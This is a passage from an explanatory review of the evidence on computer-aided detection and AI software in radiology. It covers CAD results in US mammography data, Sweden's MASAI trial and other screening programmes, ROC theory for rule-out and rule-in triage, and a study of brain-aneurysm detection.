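These data came from film mammograms and from radiologists who were still learning to use CAD, which might explain the poor results. BCSC records from 2003 to 2009 largely rule out that explanation. They include 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

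Over the range of false positive fractions seen in practice, the normalised partial area under the ROC curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it (P = 0.0023). The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, while their specificity was about one percentage point higher with it. Under the equal-spread model, the slightly stricter threshold implied by that higher specificity explains only about one of the six lost points of sensitivity. The rest could come from radiologists passing over cancers that the software had not marked. It could also come from differences between the women whose images were read with CAD and those whose images were not, since they were not randomly assigned and these radiologists typically used CAD for over 90% of their cases.

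The rarity of cancer in screening helps explain why the early promise did not last. Suppose software marks every cancer and also puts two false marks on each examination. There are four false marks for every cancer in a test set where half the women have cancer, but 400 in a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 do. Radiologists who see hundreds of false marks for each true one have good reason to start ignoring the marks, and may then dismiss a true one. Even if CAD increased detection by 20%, which is optimistic, a radiologist would still have to reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer.

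CAD programs searched for features that engineers had specified and were especially good at marking specks of calcium. Current products are usually neural networks that learn from large collections of images and can give the whole examination a score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such product, Transpara, which correctly classifies most cancers found at screening and about half of those that appear between screenings. A score also lets a clinic rank examinations by risk and treat them differently, which CAD's marks did not. Because of these differences, we can infer little about the accuracy of current software from the failure of CAD, though that failure is strong evidence that a good result on a test set does not guarantee a benefit in practice.

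### A randomised trial in Sweden

The best clinical evidence on current AI comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the Transpara software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. Radiologists in this group could use the software's output as decision support.

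The interim results covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.052). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 in the full trial, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The number of readings fell by 44%.

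Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) then reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* that cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI than with standard double reading, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes.

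The trial provides one operating point for each group and no ROC curve. Both groups had a false positive fraction of 1.5%, so the AI group's point is directly above the other, and a shift along a single curve cannot explain the difference. By a rough estimate from the equal-spread model, standard double reading lenient enough to match the AI group's sensitivity of 80.5% would have a false positive fraction of about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. It is unknown how the two ways of reading would compare at other thresholds, such as those American radiologists use.

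The gain in sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. The calculation includes cancers found at screening and those diagnosed before the next screening, but not cancers that remained undetected throughout. Based on the published rates, about 1.8 per 1,000 women in the standard group and 1.6 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. If the AI group's rate had also been 1.8, the additional cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

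The AI group had about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group 6.8, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the difference is probably cancers that will be found later in the standard group, and some might be cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

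The trial tested a whole workflow, which is its main limitation as evidence on whether AI makes a radiologist more accurate. The AI decided how many people read each case and also advised them. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The additional cancers could have come from the marks on the images, or from radiologists taking more care with examinations they knew to be high-risk. A trial could separate these effects by adding a group in which two radiologists read every case with AI support. The separation matters less to a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the whole workflow.

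### Other screening programmes

The increase in detection is not unique to Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the Korean results below, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the German and Danish ones:

| Country | Readers | Cancers per 1,000 without and with AI | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two without AI, one or two with it | 5.0, 6.4 | No significant increase in false alarms |
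| South Korea | One | 5.0, 5.7 | No significant change in recalls |
| Germany | Two | 5.7, 6.7 | Recalls 3.8%, 3.7% |
| Denmark | Two without AI, one or two with it | 7.0, 8.2 | False alarms 2.4%, 1.6% |

The Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closest to measuring what reader studies measure, because a single radiologist read each examination and the AI did not determine who else read it. It compared readings of the same women, so the ratio of the two sensitivities can be calculated without knowing the total number of cancers, as with Samuelson and Abbey's ratios. Sensitivity with AI was about 1.14 times sensitivity without it.

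That is within the range of the reader studies, where the corresponding ratio was 1.05 in the early study of Therapixel's software and 1.19 for the breast radiologists in the 2022 Korean study. Relative gains in sensitivity of this size therefore also occur in practice with current mammography software, although the gains older CAD systems showed in reader studies never did.

The German study was first published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It is by far the largest, with 463,094 women, but it was not randomised. Differences between the women or the radiologists could account for some of its gain, and the same is true of the Danish figures.

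*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI, AI-STREAM and a third trial, ScreenTrustCAD, and obtains a detection ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but it advises against using this figure because the trials addressed different questions. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI replaced one of two radiologists instead of advising them.

### When the AI decides some cases itself

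An AI product can also settle a case before any radiologist sees it. In a rule-out system, examinations that score below a set threshold count as normal, and the radiologist reads only the rest. In a rule-in system, a patient whose examination scores above a set threshold is called back whatever the radiologist thinks. MASAI used neither system, since a radiologist read every examination.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out the ROC curves for such systems. With rule-out, a case is positive only if the AI and the radiologist both call it positive. With rule-in, it is positive if either does:

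TPF (rule-out) = share of diseased cases that both call positive

TPF (rule-in) = TPF of the AI + TPF of the radiologist − share that both call positive

The same formulas give the FPF when applied to non-diseased cases. Moving the radiologist's threshold while the AI's stays fixed traces the curve.

These curves cover only part of the ROC plot. If the AI passes 55% of healthy patients to the radiologist, the rule-out curve ends at an FPF of 0.55, because the radiologist can raise false alarms only on those patients. If the AI automatically calls back 5% of healthy patients, the rule-in curve starts at an FPF of 0.05. Comparing the full area under such a curve with a radiologist's ordinary AUC would be meaningless, so Mastrianni and colleagues use a partial area over the available FPF range.

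The shape of the curve depends on how much the AI and the radiologist agree. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive fraction of 10%. A rule-out AI sends the radiologist 90% of cancers and 50% of healthy women, and a rule-in AI automatically calls back 40% of cancers and 2% of healthy women.

| Positive cases | If their judgements are independent | If they overlap as much as possible |
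|---|---|---|
| Rule-out: women with cancer | 72% | 80% |
| Rule-out: healthy women | 5% | 10% |
| Rule-in: women with cancer | 88% | 80% |
| Rule-in: healthy women | 11.8% | 10% |

Rule-out works best when the AI and the radiologist flag the same cancers but different healthy women, because the AI then removes false alarms without discarding cancers that the radiologist would have found. Rule-in works best when the AI flags cancers that the radiologist misses and both raise the same false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues prove this for a broad class of statistical models of the AI's and the radiologist's scores.

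They checked the theory against three sets of mammograms. In the set from Emory University in Atlanta, rule-out helped even though the AI was less accurate than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.847. With the AI set to remove half of the healthy cases, the radiologists' sensitivity would have fallen from 76.3% to 69.7% and their specificity would have risen from 76.8% to 88.2%. Under the equal-spread model, radiologists who reached that specificity simply by being stricter would have a sensitivity of only about 60%.

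In a Swedish data set of 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Removing the half of healthy cases with the lowest AI scores would have raised specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points. The correlation between the AI's and the radiologist's judgements was 0.67 for cancers but only 0.07 for healthy women, which suits using the AI to rule out cancer. In the third data set, a Dutch reader study, every combination of AI and radiologist did better than a typical radiologist but worse than the AI alone.

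This theory covers rule-out and rule-in systems, which apply a fixed rule, so investigators can calculate the result from separate readings by the AI and the radiologist. When the AI only advises, investigators have to observe assisted readings, because the radiologist may accept, ignore or misunderstand the output. At an unchanged threshold, a rule-out system can lower the radiologist's sensitivity but not raise it, while advice can do either.

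Radiologists' behaviour still affects the results of a rule-out system. If the AI removes half of the healthy women, the share of cancers among the remaining cases nearly doubles, and the prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would become more willing to call a case positive. Mastrianni and colleagues doubt that thresholds would stay the same. They therefore present the curves as a range of possible results, and the single points calculated from old readings are best treated as approximate.

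Rule-out is attractive because it saves time. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective analysis of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Using AI to select the examinations that needed a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In countries with single reading, such as the United States, no one would look at the images that the AI removed.

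### Brain aneurysms in routine practice

Evidence from routine practice is thinner outside breast imaging. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a prospective study at the US hospital group Northwell Health, which used software from the company Aidoc to look for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 3,856 CT scans of the blood vessels. The AI had a higher sensitivity than the radiologists (84.6% vs. 71.8%), but a smaller share of its positive findings were correct (78.2% vs. 92.7%).

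The AI identified 55 cases with an aneurysm that the radiologists had not reported, which would add 39% to what they found on their own. The radiologists did not see the AI's output, so the study measures only how much it could add. If they had seen it, they might have dismissed some of the 55 cases or accepted some of the AI's false alarms.

The published percentages imply that the radiologists found about 141 cases. Adding the 55 that the AI added gives 196, which matches the total implied by the radiologists' sensitivity. The reference standard therefore seems to include only aneurysms that the radiologists or the AI detected. Any that both missed are not counted, which makes both sensitivities look higher than they were.

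The same arithmetic suggests that the AI raised about 46 false alarms. Even if the radiologists had raised none of these false alarms themselves, about half of the AI's additional findings would have been real aneurysms. A radiologist would have far more reason to take such findings seriously than the marks made by the old mammography software.
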